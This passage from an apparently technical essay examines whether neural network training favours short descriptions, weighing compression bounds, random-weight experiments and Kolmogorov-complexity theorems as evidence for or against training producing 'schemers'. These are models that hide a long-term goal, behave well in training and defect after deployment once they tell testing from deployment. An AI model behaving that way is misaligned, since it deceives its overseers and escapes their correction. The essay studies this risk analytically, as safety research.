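A model also doesn't need a short description to perform well on new data. If we set aside 10,000 examples, train on the rest and then test the finished model once, Hoeffding's inequality limits the true error to at most 1.2 percentage points above the test error, with 95% confidence. This guarantee doesn't depend on the length of the model's description. Compression bounds are useful when labelled data are too scarce to set aside, or when we want to know how performance relates to complexity.

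### The choice of code

The analyst can choose any code, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the sample. Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, show how much this choice matters. An ordinary code gives each setting of the weights its own description, even if several settings behave identically. They instead add up the prior probabilities of all the settings that have the same loss on every input in a stated set, and use the total.

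One of their small examples has 512 possible weight settings, each of which can run at two levels of numerical precision, making 1,024 versions. Three of these versions behave identically on all 125 inputs. Naming one version takes log₂(1,024) = 10 bits, but naming the behavior these three share takes only log₂(1,024/3) ≈ 8.4 bits.

They also applied the method to complete four-layer language models. For one, the guaranteed loss was 0.684 bits per prediction when they described the weights directly, 0.633 when they compressed the description, and 0.602 when they counted all equivalent versions together. The model and its performance were the same in all three cases. The last step alone saved about 3,200 bits, or 64 times Carlsmith's limit for the schemer's advantage.

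This way of counting would remove that advantage altogether if the schemer and the aligned model had the same loss on every input in the stated set, because they would then belong to the same class and share a code length. That is reasonable for a guarantee about performance on those inputs, but it leaves out the inputs on which a schemer would defect.

Every bound in the table is similarly limited to new data from the same source as the training data. Lamb and colleagues' guarantee no longer applies if the model that the judge monitors gets a different system prompt (its standing instructions) or different kinds of requests. A schemer that does well on data from the training source satisfies the bound as well as an aligned model does, even if it fails on every task once it sees a sign of deployment that never occurs in that data.

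### Short descriptions are still rare

Defenders of the simplicity argument can best reply that informative bounds tell us something about trained networks. Under any code fixed in advance, at most 2ᴸ candidates have descriptions of L bits or fewer. If training chose at random among all the functions that fit its data, it would almost never pick one of these few. Yet researchers repeatedly find that general-purpose codes, not fitted to the training examples, can describe trained networks or close approximations to them briefly enough for an informative bound. Something about the data, the architecture or the training process must be responsible.

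I think this reply is right, and it is further evidence against counting all functions equally. How much it tells us about training depends on where the short description came from. Zhu and colleagues and Lamb and colleagues restricted the adapters so severely that training could produce only short descriptions. Their results show that short solutions exist and that gradient descent can find them when no others are available. Finzi and colleagues rounded the weights of models trained in the ordinary way, so their result says more about ordinary training. But the descriptions of the larger models are still billions of bits long, and are short only relative to the number of tokens.

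Finzi and colleagues also estimate the information in a model without storing its weights. In their method, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender uses the model to encode the first piece of text, the receiver decodes it, and both then train their models on it in the same way. They repeat this until the receiver has all the text and the same trained model as the sender. The total number of bits sent, minus the number needed to encode all the text with the finished model, estimates how many bits of information the model contains. Across the Pythia models, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights. It was larger than the number of bits needed to store the rounded weights, but the trend suggests that it would become smaller at around 20 to 30 billion weights.

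This supports the view that large models are much simpler than their number of weights suggests. But Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't explain why the complexity is low. The estimate depends on how quickly the loss falls during training.

The fine-tuning bounds come closer to the comparison that matters for schemers because they measure conditional complexity. They don't count the bits needed to describe the original model, just as a comparison of goals alone doesn't count the bits needed to describe the world model. But this means that if Qwen3.5-4B had a hidden long-term goal before Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned it, that goal would add nothing to their 3,426 bits. Neither study compares how many bits different goals need.

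Even a clear preference for short descriptions could be too coarse to favor schemers. A training procedure might choose with equal probability among all the solutions that fit the data and have descriptions of at most a million bits. Every network it produces would satisfy the bound with L equal to a million, and it would never choose any of the far more numerous solutions with longer descriptions. But it would be equally likely to choose a particular solution of 900,000 bits and one of 900,050. Under the proportional rule, the shorter solution would be 2⁵⁰ times as likely. Both procedures are consistent with the compression bounds, so we can distinguish them only by measuring how often training arrives at particular solutions.

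## Does training favour simple functions?

Researchers can study a network's inductive bias without training it, by drawing all its weights at random many times and recording which functions it computes most often. In small networks, simple functions come up far more often than complex ones. Much of this bias seems to carry over to networks trained with gradient descent, though gradient descent also adds biases of its own.

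### Drawing networks at random

Valle Pérez and colleagues ran this experiment on their networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each. They identified each function by its string of 128 outputs. In ten billion draws, some functions came up again and again. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and that many draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice.

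They ranked the functions from most to least common and found that Zipf's law fits the probabilities well:

P = 1 / (128 · ln 2 · rank)

This formula gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%, the tenth most common 0.11%, and the rarest about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹. The estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude comes from the formula. Most of that range is extrapolation, because ten billion draws can't measure probabilities much below one in ten billion. Drawing the weights from a different distribution made very little difference.

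The common functions were also simple by the Lempel-Ziv count, and the probabilities stayed under a limit of the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(f) + b)

Here K̃(f) is the estimated complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on the function. The pattern also held for two other measures of complexity. Probability fell as the shortest Boolean expression for the function got longer, and as the output became more sensitive to changes in the input.

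Valle Pérez and colleagues found a similar trend in a larger network with random weights that labelled 1,000 photographs. In that test they measured sensitivity (roughly, how many images lie close to others that the network would label differently), so the result is weaker evidence about program length.

### Is the bound empty?

The limit on P(f) has a theoretical counterpart that uses true Kolmogorov complexity:

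P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + O(1))

The O(1) term is a constant that doesn't depend on the function. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith worries that this result is "fairly vacuous" because it seems to apply to any distribution over weights.

The derivation shows why. For any distribution that a program can compute, an efficient code gives each function a codeword of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. A program that contains a description of the network and of the distribution of its random weights can reconstruct this code and decode the codeword. So

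K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c

where c is the length of that description plus the decoder. Rearranging this gives the bound, and no step relies on any special property of neural networks. A distribution that gives all 2¹²⁸ functions the same probability satisfies the bound too, although it has no bias toward anything.

The theorem implies that a network with a short description can't give a high probability to a function with a very long one. But the constant c has to include the length of a program that describes the network and works out the probabilities, which would probably be at least several hundred bits in an ordinary programming language. No function in the seven-input experiment needs much more than 128 bits. With c that large, the right-hand side is greater than 1 for every function in the experiment, so the bound doesn't restrict their probabilities. A 50-bit difference between a schemer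 and an aligned model would also be small compared with c.

Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't prove there is a bias. It implies only that if some functions are much more probable than others, the probable ones will be simple. The evidence for a bias comes from measurements using Lempel-Ziv complexity, which depends only on the list of outputs, so a function doesn't count as simple just because the network often computes it. Carlsmith finds these measurements more substantive than the theorem. That seems right, because the measured result isn't trivially true, and some networks have a much weaker bias.

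### Making the bias weaker or stronger

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) deliberately weakened the bias toward simple functions. They used ten-layer networks with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, in place of the ReLU. In such networks, increasing the spread of the starting weights leads to a "chaotic" regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. The bias weakened as they raised the standard deviation of the weights from 1 to 8. The same change barely affected ReLU networks.

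They then trained the tanh networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. There are 2⁶⁴ functions that fit such a training set, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than guessing. The networks with a spread of 1 generalized well when the target function was simple, but those with a spread of 8 did much worse. Both did badly on very complex targets.

Even at a spread of 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This wasn't enough, because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each has a probability of about 2⁻ᵃᴷ, their total probability is proportional to

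2ᴷ · 2⁻ᵃᴷ = 2^((1−a)K)

When a is 1, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. When a is 0.9, functions of complexity 100 are, as a group, 256 (2⁸) times as likely as functions of complexity 20, although each simple function is still far more likely than each complex one. Mingard and colleagues found that a spread of 1 makes the levels nearly equal, while a spread of 8 makes complex functions far more likely as a group.

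The proportional rule corresponds to a = 1, which makes a 50-bit advantage worth a factor of 2⁵⁰. With a = 0.9, it would be worth a factor of 2⁴⁵. These small ReLU networks roughly follow the rule, at least for functions common enough to measure. But the experiments compared how common each whole input-output table was with its compressed length. They did not compare two models that contain different goals and behave alike.

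Mingard (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, adds that tanh networks in the chaotic regime lose the bias towards simple functions in the limit of infinite depth, where every function is equally likely. The bound still holds for these networks, which confirms that it can't establish a preference for simplicity on its own.

The thesis also studies a way to strengthen the bias. Weight decay is a standard addition to training that pulls weights toward zero. Mingard applied it to a network whose main weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, and which corresponds exactly to a logical formula such as "(A and B) or (not C)". Each nonzero weight in its first layer stands for one mention of a variable. Pulling weights to zero therefore shortens the formula, and weight decay multiplies a function's probability by roughly

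e^(−λ · length of its shortest formula)

where λ is the strength of the decay. With weight decay, the network learned simple targets from fewer examples. One target was the parity of four inputs, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Here the network found the shortest formula exactly. Weight decay didn't help with the most complex targets. The discrete weights ruled out ordinary gradient descent, so Mingard trained this network mainly by a random search that tends to accept improvements. A greedier search, closer to gradient descent, gave similar results.

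Parity also shows that a short program doesn't guarantee a high probability. To compute the parity of seven inputs, a program only has to count the ones and check whether the total is odd. Written as a formula of the kind this network uses, the same function needs 64 clauses with seven variables each, or 448 variable occurrences. Networks with random weights almost never compute it. In Mingard's experiments, the trained network never did better than chance on this function, and more training data made it worse. The theoretical bound allows a simple function to be improbable, because it only sets a maximum probability, which is lower for more complex functions. A schemer could likewise have a very short program and still be improbable, if the network's architecture makes that program awkward to implement.

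### Does gradient descent inherit the bias?

Gradient descent could have a very different bias from a process that draws weights at random until some fit the training data. To compare the two, researchers start with the probability that random weights produce each function, discard every function that disagrees with the training data, and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, which gives the Bayesian posterior. They then train many networks from different starting weights and count how often each function results.

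Valle Pérez and colleagues found close agreement, with some scatter, for a seven-input target of medium complexity. They used two variants of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. Plain SGD failed to fit the training data. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020) extended the comparison to a range of architectures and datasets. How often SGD found a function correlated strongly with the function's posterior probability. The smaller differences that remained depended on settings such as batch size and learning rate.

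The tanh experiment supports this view. Mingard and colleagues used the random-weight probabilities to predict how complex the trained networks' functions would be, and the predictions matched the main trends at both spreads. With a spread of 8, training did not correct for the bad starting distribution and typically found functions more complex than the target.

If this agreement held for large models, it would be good evidence for low path dependence. We could predict how often each function appears without knowing the path training took, even though individual runs could differ. In the tanh experiment, 1,000 runs on the same data produced many different functions. Hubinger's simplicity argument depends on this kind of predictability, but even with it, training could produce a schemer in one run and an aligned model in the next.

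The agreement is best in very wide networks, as theory predicts. The internal representations of these networks barely change during training. Mingard's thesis examines how the agreement breaks down once networks learn new features, as language models do. The evidence is therefore weakest for the models that arguments about schemers concern.

### The volume hypothesis

The volume hypothesis is the claim that, among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well occupy a much larger volume than those that generalize badly. Gradient descent would then generalize well simply because it is likely to land in the larger region. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, describe two earlier tests that seemed to conflict. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights until a network fitted up to 32 examples, and the resulting networks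 generalized worse than trained ones. Yang and colleagues (2026) used much more data and a method borrowed from physics, and found that typical networks with low training loss often generalized as well as trained ones, or better.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They studied image classifiers in which every weight is either 1 or −1. The smallest has 75,958 weights, which gives 2^75,958 possible settings. That is far too many to try them all, so they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. The walk keeps a running estimate of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, and steers away from combinations it has already visited often. Some runs took more than three weeks.

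The table gives their results for the smallest network on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). "Typical random fit" is the most common test accuracy among all settings that classify every training example correctly.

| Images | Training examples | Typical random fit | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
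| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the data grow, which would reconcile the earlier results. The trend is clear in all their networks from 30 to 300 examples. It is less clear from 300 to 600, because the gap grew in four of their twelve comparisons. The trend also depends on how we measure the gap. Measured as a ratio of errors, the advantage grew on the digits, where the typical random fit made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained network with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. On the clothing images, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

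These results count against the idea that volume alone determines the outcome, at least for small datasets. They are weaker evidence for path dependence, because gradient descent could have a consistent bias that leads different runs to similar solutions. When the smallest network was trained on 600 examples, with gradient descent using the whole training set at each step, its accuracy on the digits varied by only about half a percentage point between runs. If gradient descent does have such a bias, an argument about schemers would have to include it as well as the volumes, but could still ignore the particular path each run takes.

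Nobody has measured these volumes at the scale of large language models. Such models train on far more than 600 examples, which might make volume matter more, but they also have many more weights, which can take many more values. Like the compression bounds, the test can't distinguish a schemer from an aligned model.

### Solutions that training can't reach

A solution can correspond to many weight settings and still be hard for gradient descent to find. Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry discuss this problem in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* Lucius had given a talk suggesting that simple functions correspond to exponentially more weight settings than complex ones, so that fitting a large network roughly approximates a search for short programs. Dmitry objected that gradient descent prefers the most efficient solution it can reach by small changes from its current one, which may not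 be the best overall, so a "learning story" must lead from a random start to the final algorithm. Lucius agreed, and described the talk as a simplified first version. Kaarel compared this to evolution, which has produced eyes and brains but struggles to produce wheels, even though wheels are a simple idea.

Their main example is again parity. Suppose each input has 30 bits, and the label is the parity of some hidden subset of them. Simple algebra can identify the subset from a modest number of examples. The problem is very hard for gradient descent, because a network that uses the correct subset except for one bit gets half of random examples right, the same as a network that uses a completely wrong subset. The loss therefore gives almost no information about how to change the weights.

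Parity's low prior probability only partly explains why training has difficulty learning it. A fairly small network can compute the parity of 30 bits. Buzaglo and colleagues' argument about surplus neurons therefore implies that a learner that drew random weights until they fitted the training examples should need only some thousands of examples, out of about a billion possible inputs, to get parity right. It would need an impractically large number of draws, but the posterior would favour parity. Gradient descent on the same examples would usually learn a different function.

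So the path training takes to a function can matter even if the function is simple. Carlsmith considers the opposite possibility, that training will "find a way" to whichever kind of model it favours, perhaps because a space with so many dimensions nearly always offers one. Parity is a counterexample to the general claim, but it is less clear whether scheming resembles parity. A model that already plans and understands its training could perhaps become a schemer through a small change to its goal. The path would then be short, and the volumes of weight space would matter more. If scheming improves training performance only once the model has a long-term goal, knowledge of the training process and a plan to play along, partial progress might bring no improvement, as with parity. The experiments on random weights don't distinguish these cases.

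### When more data changes the preferred solution

A preference for simplicity can also give way as the amount of data increases. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare trained networks with an ideal learner that minimizes the total length of a two-part code for the labels. A crude rule is cheap to describe but costs something on every example, while an accurate rule has a high fixed cost and a low cost per example. The ideal learner switches from the crude rule to the accurate one when the number of training examples reaches

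N = (extra bits for the accurate model) / (bits saved per example)

A benchmark built from images of handwritten digits tests this. The network has to decide whether a digit is at least 5. Each digit is red or green, and the color matches the label in most images. In one setup it matches in 75% of them, while the shape of the digit always gives the right answer. Correcting the mistakes made by relying on color then takes about 0.81 bits per label. If recognizing shapes took 2,000 more bits than recognizing colors (an invented figure), relying on shape would take fewer bits in total after about 2,500 examples. As the theory predicts, networks trained on few images relied on color, and networks trained on many relied on shape.

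In a second setup, the desired rule is the simpler one. The shape predicts the label correctly only 85% of the time, and color alone is useless because its meaning reverses in half of the images. A column of pixels at the edge of each image carries one of 100 "watermarks", which reveal whether the color's meaning is reversed. A network that memorizes the watermarks can combine them with the color and get every label right. Networks used the shape when they had a moderate amount of data and switched to the watermarks when they had a lot. Adding watermarks makes the watermark rule more complex, which should delay the switch.

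Marty and colleagues varied the reliability of the features and the number of watermarks, and found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted and observed switching points. The ideal learner switches all at once, but the networks switched gradually, probably because a real network can use a bit of both features.

The match is impressive, but the measure of simplicity is close to what it is used to predict. To estimate the bits in a model, Marty and colleagues trained the same kind of network on data in which only one feature was informative, then added up its extra loss before it had fully learned the feature. So a feature counts as simple if the network learns it from few examples. The result shows that we can predict a network's choice between features from how quickly it learns each one separately. It doesn't show that the network prefers the shortest program. The tests also used only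 small networks with two hidden layers.

If a schemer and an aligned model do equally well in training, neither saves any bits per example over the other, so more data of the same kind never produces a switch between them. More data helps against a color shortcut because relying on color keeps causing mistakes. The watermark setup resembles scheming more closely, since the network learns to recognize which environment it is in and acts accordingly. But the network learns this because doing so improves its training score, which a disposition to defect after deployment doesn't do.

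Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining makes complex features easier to learn, because the network has already learned much of what it needs. This fits Carlsmith's point that a complicated goal may take few extra bits once a model has the relevant concepts. An ideal learner that minimises description length would prefer the shorter of two equally accurate models even if they differed by a single bit. We can't tell from the benchmark whether real networks are nearly that sensitive, because the estimates of description length and of the switching points are both noisy.

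### Low frequency in which space?

Belrose and Pope argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the known biases of neural networks count against schemers. One of their reasons is that networks are biased toward low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little as their inputs change. A schemer would have to change its behavior dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could get away with misbehaving.

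Frequency is a property of a function over some space of inputs, which for an image classifier is usually the pixel values. If the input is a single number, we can write the function as a sum of waves, and a low-frequency function is made mostly of slow ones. With yes-or-no inputs, parities replace the waves, and a parity's frequency is the number of inputs it depends on. The parity of all seven inputs has the highest possible frequency, since changing any one input reverses the output.

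The experiments with random weights support Belrose and Pope's premise for small networks. Functions that are sensitive to their inputs are improbable, and parity is among the hardest to learn. The bias towards simple functions weakens in networks that amplify small differences between inputs.

The idea is harder to apply to a language model, because text has no obvious measure of distance. If distance is the number of words changed, any useful model has to be very sensitive to small changes. Replacing "France" with "Germany" in a question about capitals should change the answer. An aligned assistant should help someone who asks how to kill a frozen process on a computer and refuse someone who asks how to kill a person. If networks are biased against such sharp responses to single words, ordinary training overcomes that bias.

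One could instead measure distance inside the model. A language model first turns each token into a long list of numbers, so changing one word replaces a whole list. The later layers can then move two similar texts much farther apart. Suppose some internal quantity is 0 when the model classifies its situation as a test and 10 when it confidently rules that out. If the model's tendency to defect goes from 0 to 1 over that range, it needs a slope of only 0.1. If the quantity moved by just 0.1 between the two situations, the slope would have to be 10, a hundred times as steep. A smooth function of the model's internal representation can therefore respond sharply to a small change in the text.

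The argument from low frequency doesn't address how far apart a real model places testing and deployment, which is an empirical question. A model that understands its situation well enough to scheme can presumably tell the two apart. The cues it uses needn't be subtle either, since a cautious schemer has reason to wait for overwhelming evidence that it is safe to defect.

In a reply to the essay, Carlsmith questions whether a schemer's behavior is inconsistent in the relevant sense. A schemer pursues the same goal in training and after deployment, and acts differently because its circumstances change. If the bias applies to how a model's goal varies with its input, a schemer fully satisfies it.

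The argument still has some force against one kind of schemer. If a model represents a deployment situation almost exactly as it represents its training tasks, a bias toward smooth functions makes it likely to keep behaving as it did in training. Defecting there would require a steep change in behaviour that no training example had rewarded.

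## When do short weights and short programs coincide?

A short description of a network's weights always gives a short program for the function they compute. The reverse holds only if the network can run programs and the code used to describe its weights can store a program in few bits. Theorems from 2025 and 2026 identify such networks, but they allow the two lengths to differ by much more than the 50 bits or so that a schemer might save.

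### From weights to a program

Suppose we have written down a network's weights in L bits. To get a program for the network's function f, we add a fixed piece of software that decodes the weights and runs the network on any input. So

K(f) ≤ L + c

where c is the length of that software. It depends on the architecture and on the code for the weights, but it is the same for every network of that type. For a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, a bare implementation takes a few hundred lines, so c could easily be tens of thousands of bits.

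The inequality rules out a network that has a short description but computes a very complex function. It allows a network with a long description to compute a simple function, as in the one-unit network whose weight had a thousand random digits. That function could also be computed using weights with a short description. Whether this is true of every function with a short program is a harder question.

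### From a program to weights

In many architectures, short weights and short programs do not coincide. An ordinary feedforward network passes its input through each layer once, so it performs a fixed number of steps. A program can repeat one line a million times, but a network needs new weights for each repetition unless its layers share them. For parity, going from seven inputs to 30 barely changes the program, but Mingard's formula-like network would need about 16 billion variable occurrences instead of 448.

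A network avoids this problem if it uses the same weights at every step and has somewhere to write intermediate results. Some of its weights can then act as an interpreter, while others hold the program. If the interpreter takes i bits to describe, and each bit of the program adds r bits to the description of the weights, then the shortest description satisfies

L ≤ r · K(f) + i

Short weights and short programs coincide up to a constant only if r is 1. Much of the work in proving the theorems is finding a way to store the program compactly.

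### Counting nonzero weights

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies a looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers again and again. The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ, up to a fixed maximum size.
- The network's working text grows by one symbol after each pass, which gives it unlimited memory.
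- Attention, the step that moves information between positions, looks only at the highest-scoring position and averages over ties. Intermediate results are exact fractions.
- The network can have any width, and the function f gives an output for every input string.

Under these assumptions,

smallest possible value of Σ|θᵢ|ᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

as K(f) goes to infinity. The sum runs over all the weights, and with p = 2 it is the quantity that weight decay penalizes. If every weight is 0, δ or −δ, the left side is just the number of nonzero weights. The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1.

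The logarithm appears because a nonzero weight carries information through its position. There are about 2¹¹⁴⁰⁰ ways to place 1,000 ones in a 1,000-by-1,000 grid, so the pattern can encode about 11,400 bits, or more than 11 per nonzero entry. A larger grid has more positions, so each nonzero entry can encode more bits.

To turn a network into a program, Musat lists the nonzero weights and their positions. With N weights of size δ, this takes about N log₂ N bits, plus a constant number of bits per weight. To turn a program into a network, he encodes the program as a pattern of nonzero entries in a square matrix. Two counters step through the rows and columns, and the network copies one entry into the working text on each pass. Once it has copied the whole program, a fixed set of weights simulates a universal machine that runs the program.

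The limit is a poor guide to programs of realistic length. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights, but the matrix in Musat's proof has about 375,000. A different matrix could have fewer, but convergence is slow. With the proof's matrix, the count comes within 10% of the formula only when programs reach about 2³⁷⁷ bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

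If a schemer's program is 50 bits shorter than an aligned model's million-bit program, the formula predicts that the schemer needs about two fewer nonzero weights out of 50,000. But an error of one bit per weight in the conversion from weights to programs adds up to 50,000 bits, so the theorem can't establish which model has the smaller norm.

Musat also proves that if we train with weight decay and tune its strength to the difficulty of the task, the best possible solution compresses the data about as well as the ideal two-part code, in which the model takes K(f) bits. Again, "about as well" means that the ratio approaches 1. He notes that the two methods need not yield the same function. One could yield a schemer and the other an aligned model, and the total lengths could still be close enough for the result to hold.

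The result also doesn't extend to counting weight settings. Suppose we draw all the weights independently at random in larger and larger networks. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, networks with a small norm almost never appear. If it stays finite, almost no network ever produces any output. Musat leaves open whether the networks in the first case might favor short programs in some other way. An exponential penalty on the norm doesn't give a usable prior either, because the penalty grows only as K/log K while the number of functions grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so the total probability would be infinite.

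The theorem is therefore more relevant to arguments about the simplest schemer than to arguments about the number of schemers. Even for the simplest schemer, it concerns the best possible solution and doesn't show whether training finds that solution.

### A short solution that training misses

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, choose a code for the weights that gives the program length itself, without the logarithm. Their transformers read a whole input at once and assign it a label. The number of layers grows with the program's time limit, and the context length grows with its memory limit.

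Their construction puts the program in front of the input as a series of learned "prompt tokens", and the other weights act as an interpreter. They give the weights that hold a program of |z| bits a code length of |z| bits, and give zero probability to weights that don't correspond to a program. They prove that the shortest combined description of the model and the labels is then longer than the best that programs can achieve within the same time and memory limits by at most a constant, which doesn't depend on the data.

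In this theorem, short weights and short programs coincide because Shaw and colleagues chose a prior that makes them do so. Ordinary training has no such prior. A second theorem covers a more flexible prior, a mixture of bell curves, which gradient descent can work with. This second theorem assumes that all layers share the same weights and that groups of weights share a prior.

Whether short weights and short programs coincide also depends on how the network stores the program. With rounded weights, shared layers and a prompt of adjustable length, the weights take at most |z| + log R bits plus a constant, where |z| is the program's length and R is the memory limit. If the program is instead stored in the network's main weight matrices, the number of weights in the construction grows as |z|². For long programs, Musat's matrix also has many more entries than the program has bits, but nearly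 all of them are zero and add nothing to the norm.

Shaw and colleagues then tested whether training finds the short solutions. They trained transformers to compute parity and evaluated them on longer inputs than those used in training. They also built a solution by hand, using a compiler that turns programs into weights.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer inputs |
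|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | Not reported | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Shortest description | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Shortest description | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The hand-built solution is about 3,000 times shorter than the one training found, so it scores far better on the objective. Ordinary optimizers failed to find it from random weights even though they were minimizing description length directly. The same happened in a simpler test where a two-layer network only had to reproduce its input. In that test, the mixture of bell curves had collapsed into a single peak, so it no longer strongly rewarded using a few exact values.

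These experiments are small, and parity is unusually hard for gradient descent, so a different optimizer might do better. But they suggest that even if the shortest solution is a schemer, training might not find it. Training missed a solution that would have saved 2.8 million bits, so we can't assume that it will find one that saves another 50 bits.

### Bushnaq's bound

The theorems so far concern the single best network. In *From SLT to AIT* (2025), Lucius Bushnaq instead studies a learner that averages over all weight settings. He proves an upper bound on its total prediction error.

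The learner starts with a uniform prior over a bounded region of weight space. It predicts each label by averaging the predictions of all the networks, weighted by their current probabilities, and updates by Bayes' rule when it sees the right answer. Now choose any reference network. Consider all the weight settings whose predictions match the reference network's to within ε bits on every possible input, and suppose that they make up a fraction 2⁻ᴮ of the prior. After n labels,

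learner's total error ≤ reference network's total error + nε + B

Here B is the number of bits needed to locate the reference network in weight space to the chosen tolerance. Each network in the matching region assigns the observed labels at least 2^(−nε) times the probability that the reference network assigns them. The region has weight 2⁻ᴮ in the learner's average, so the learner assigns the labels at least 2^(−B−nε) times the reference network's probability. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

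For example, suppose a reference network has an average error of 0.1 bits per label, and that it takes a million bits to locate it to within 0.01 bits per label. Over 100 million labels, the learner's total error is at most

10 million + 1 million + 1 million = 12 million bits

or 0.12 bits per label. A smaller tolerance would reduce the second term but increase the third.

This closely resembles a classic result about Solomonoff induction, which is Bayesian learning over all programs with a prior that favors shorter ones. According to *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024), if the shortest program that generates a data stream has N bits, the learner makes fewer than N mistakes and then predicts perfectly.

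Unlike the compression bounds, Bushnaq's bound doesn't require the examples to come independently from one source. It still applies if the inputs change after training, as long as the learner keeps receiving correct labels and we count its errors on the new inputs. That makes it more relevant to schemers, but it limits only the total error, not when the errors occur. Giving the right answer a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ on a single input after deployment adds 50 bits to the total, so a bound that allows a million bits for locating the reference network can't exclude such a mistake.

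### Two conjectures

Bushnaq asks whether learning over weights is nearly the same as learning over programs, and splits the question into two conjectures. The first is that a learner that averages over programs does nearly as well as any given network. The learner's total error would exceed the network's by at most the number of bits needed to locate the network and describe its architecture. This is again the easy direction, since a program can simulate a network. Bushnaq thinks something like this conjecture is true, provided the learner has enough time and memory.

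The second conjecture is that a learner that averages over network weights does nearly as well as any given program. Its total error would exceed the program's by at most the length of the program plus the bits needed to build a universal machine inside the network. If both conjectures held, switching from programs to networks would make little more difference than switching between programming languages.

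Bushnaq expects the second conjecture to fail for arbitrary architectures. His definition of a neural network covers any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and he doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials acts much like one over programs. The conjecture might hold for networks that can run programs, such as transformers that write out intermediate steps, but he tried and failed to prove this.

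Unused storage causes the difficulty. Suppose the network stores each bit of the program in its own neuron. A short program leaves many neurons spare, and their weights should be free to take any value, like the padding after the end of a program. A very negative bias can switch a spare neuron off, but then the bias is no longer free, and the other weights must stay small enough not to switch the neuron back on. Bushnaq therefore kept getting a factor greater than 1 in front of the program's length, the same kind of factor as r above. He doesn't know whether a better construction would remove it or whether the architecture needs some further property.

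Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland also leave this question open in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026). They cite Buzaglo and colleagues' proof that wide networks favor functions that narrow ones can compute, but note that a narrow network is not quite the same as a short program. They write that it remains to be seen whether the bias extends to all short programs and what it means for practical training methods.

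### All inputs or only the training inputs?

Bushnaq's matching region resembles the one that defines the learning coefficient λ, which measures how quickly the volume of low-loss weight settings shrinks as we lower the allowed loss. But λ uses the average loss on the training distribution, while his region requires agreement on every possible input.

An aligned model and a schemer can behave identically on all training inputs. Bushnaq's region around the aligned model still excludes the schemer if ε is small, because the two behave differently after deployment. A region based on training loss can't separate them by their behavior, because they have the same training loss.

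The choice of measure affects how many bits it takes to specify a schemer. In the earlier example, 20 bits of a schemer's program named its goal. If each goal leads to different behavior on some possible input, we need all 20 bits to locate a particular schemer by Bushnaq's measure. If changing the goal never changes what the model does in training, those bits add nothing by the training measure. Similarly, machinery for recognizing a safe moment to defect adds bits by Bushnaq's measure, but if it stays inactive throughout training, its exact settings may add almost none by the training measure. Carlsmith's objection that a schemer may need extra parts is therefore stronger under Bushnaq's measure than under the training measure.

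The learning coefficient can still differ between the two models. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, show that two algorithms with identical outputs can have different learning coefficients, because small errors in their instructions affect them differently. A Bayesian learner could then favor the schemer or the aligned model because of its internal structure, without any evidence about how either would behave after deployment.

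Bushnaq points out that we can tighten his bound by leaving out inputs we are sure will never occur, such as extremely bright images for an image classifier. For a schemer, we would have to keep the situations in which it might defect, which are hard to list in advance. He also asks how much the two measures differ in real networks, and whether the sampling methods that estimate λ could estimate his volume too.

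### Learning coefficient or program length?

Even for a learner that averages over programs, program length may not be the quantity that matters most. Murfet and Troiani start with a Turing machine's table of instructions, which specifies what to write, where to move and which state to enter next. They replace each instruction with a probability distribution over possible instructions. This places ordinary programs in a continuous space, like the settings of a network's weights.

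In such a space, a Bayesian learner's preference between two programs depends on

n · (loss per example) + λ ln n + smaller terms

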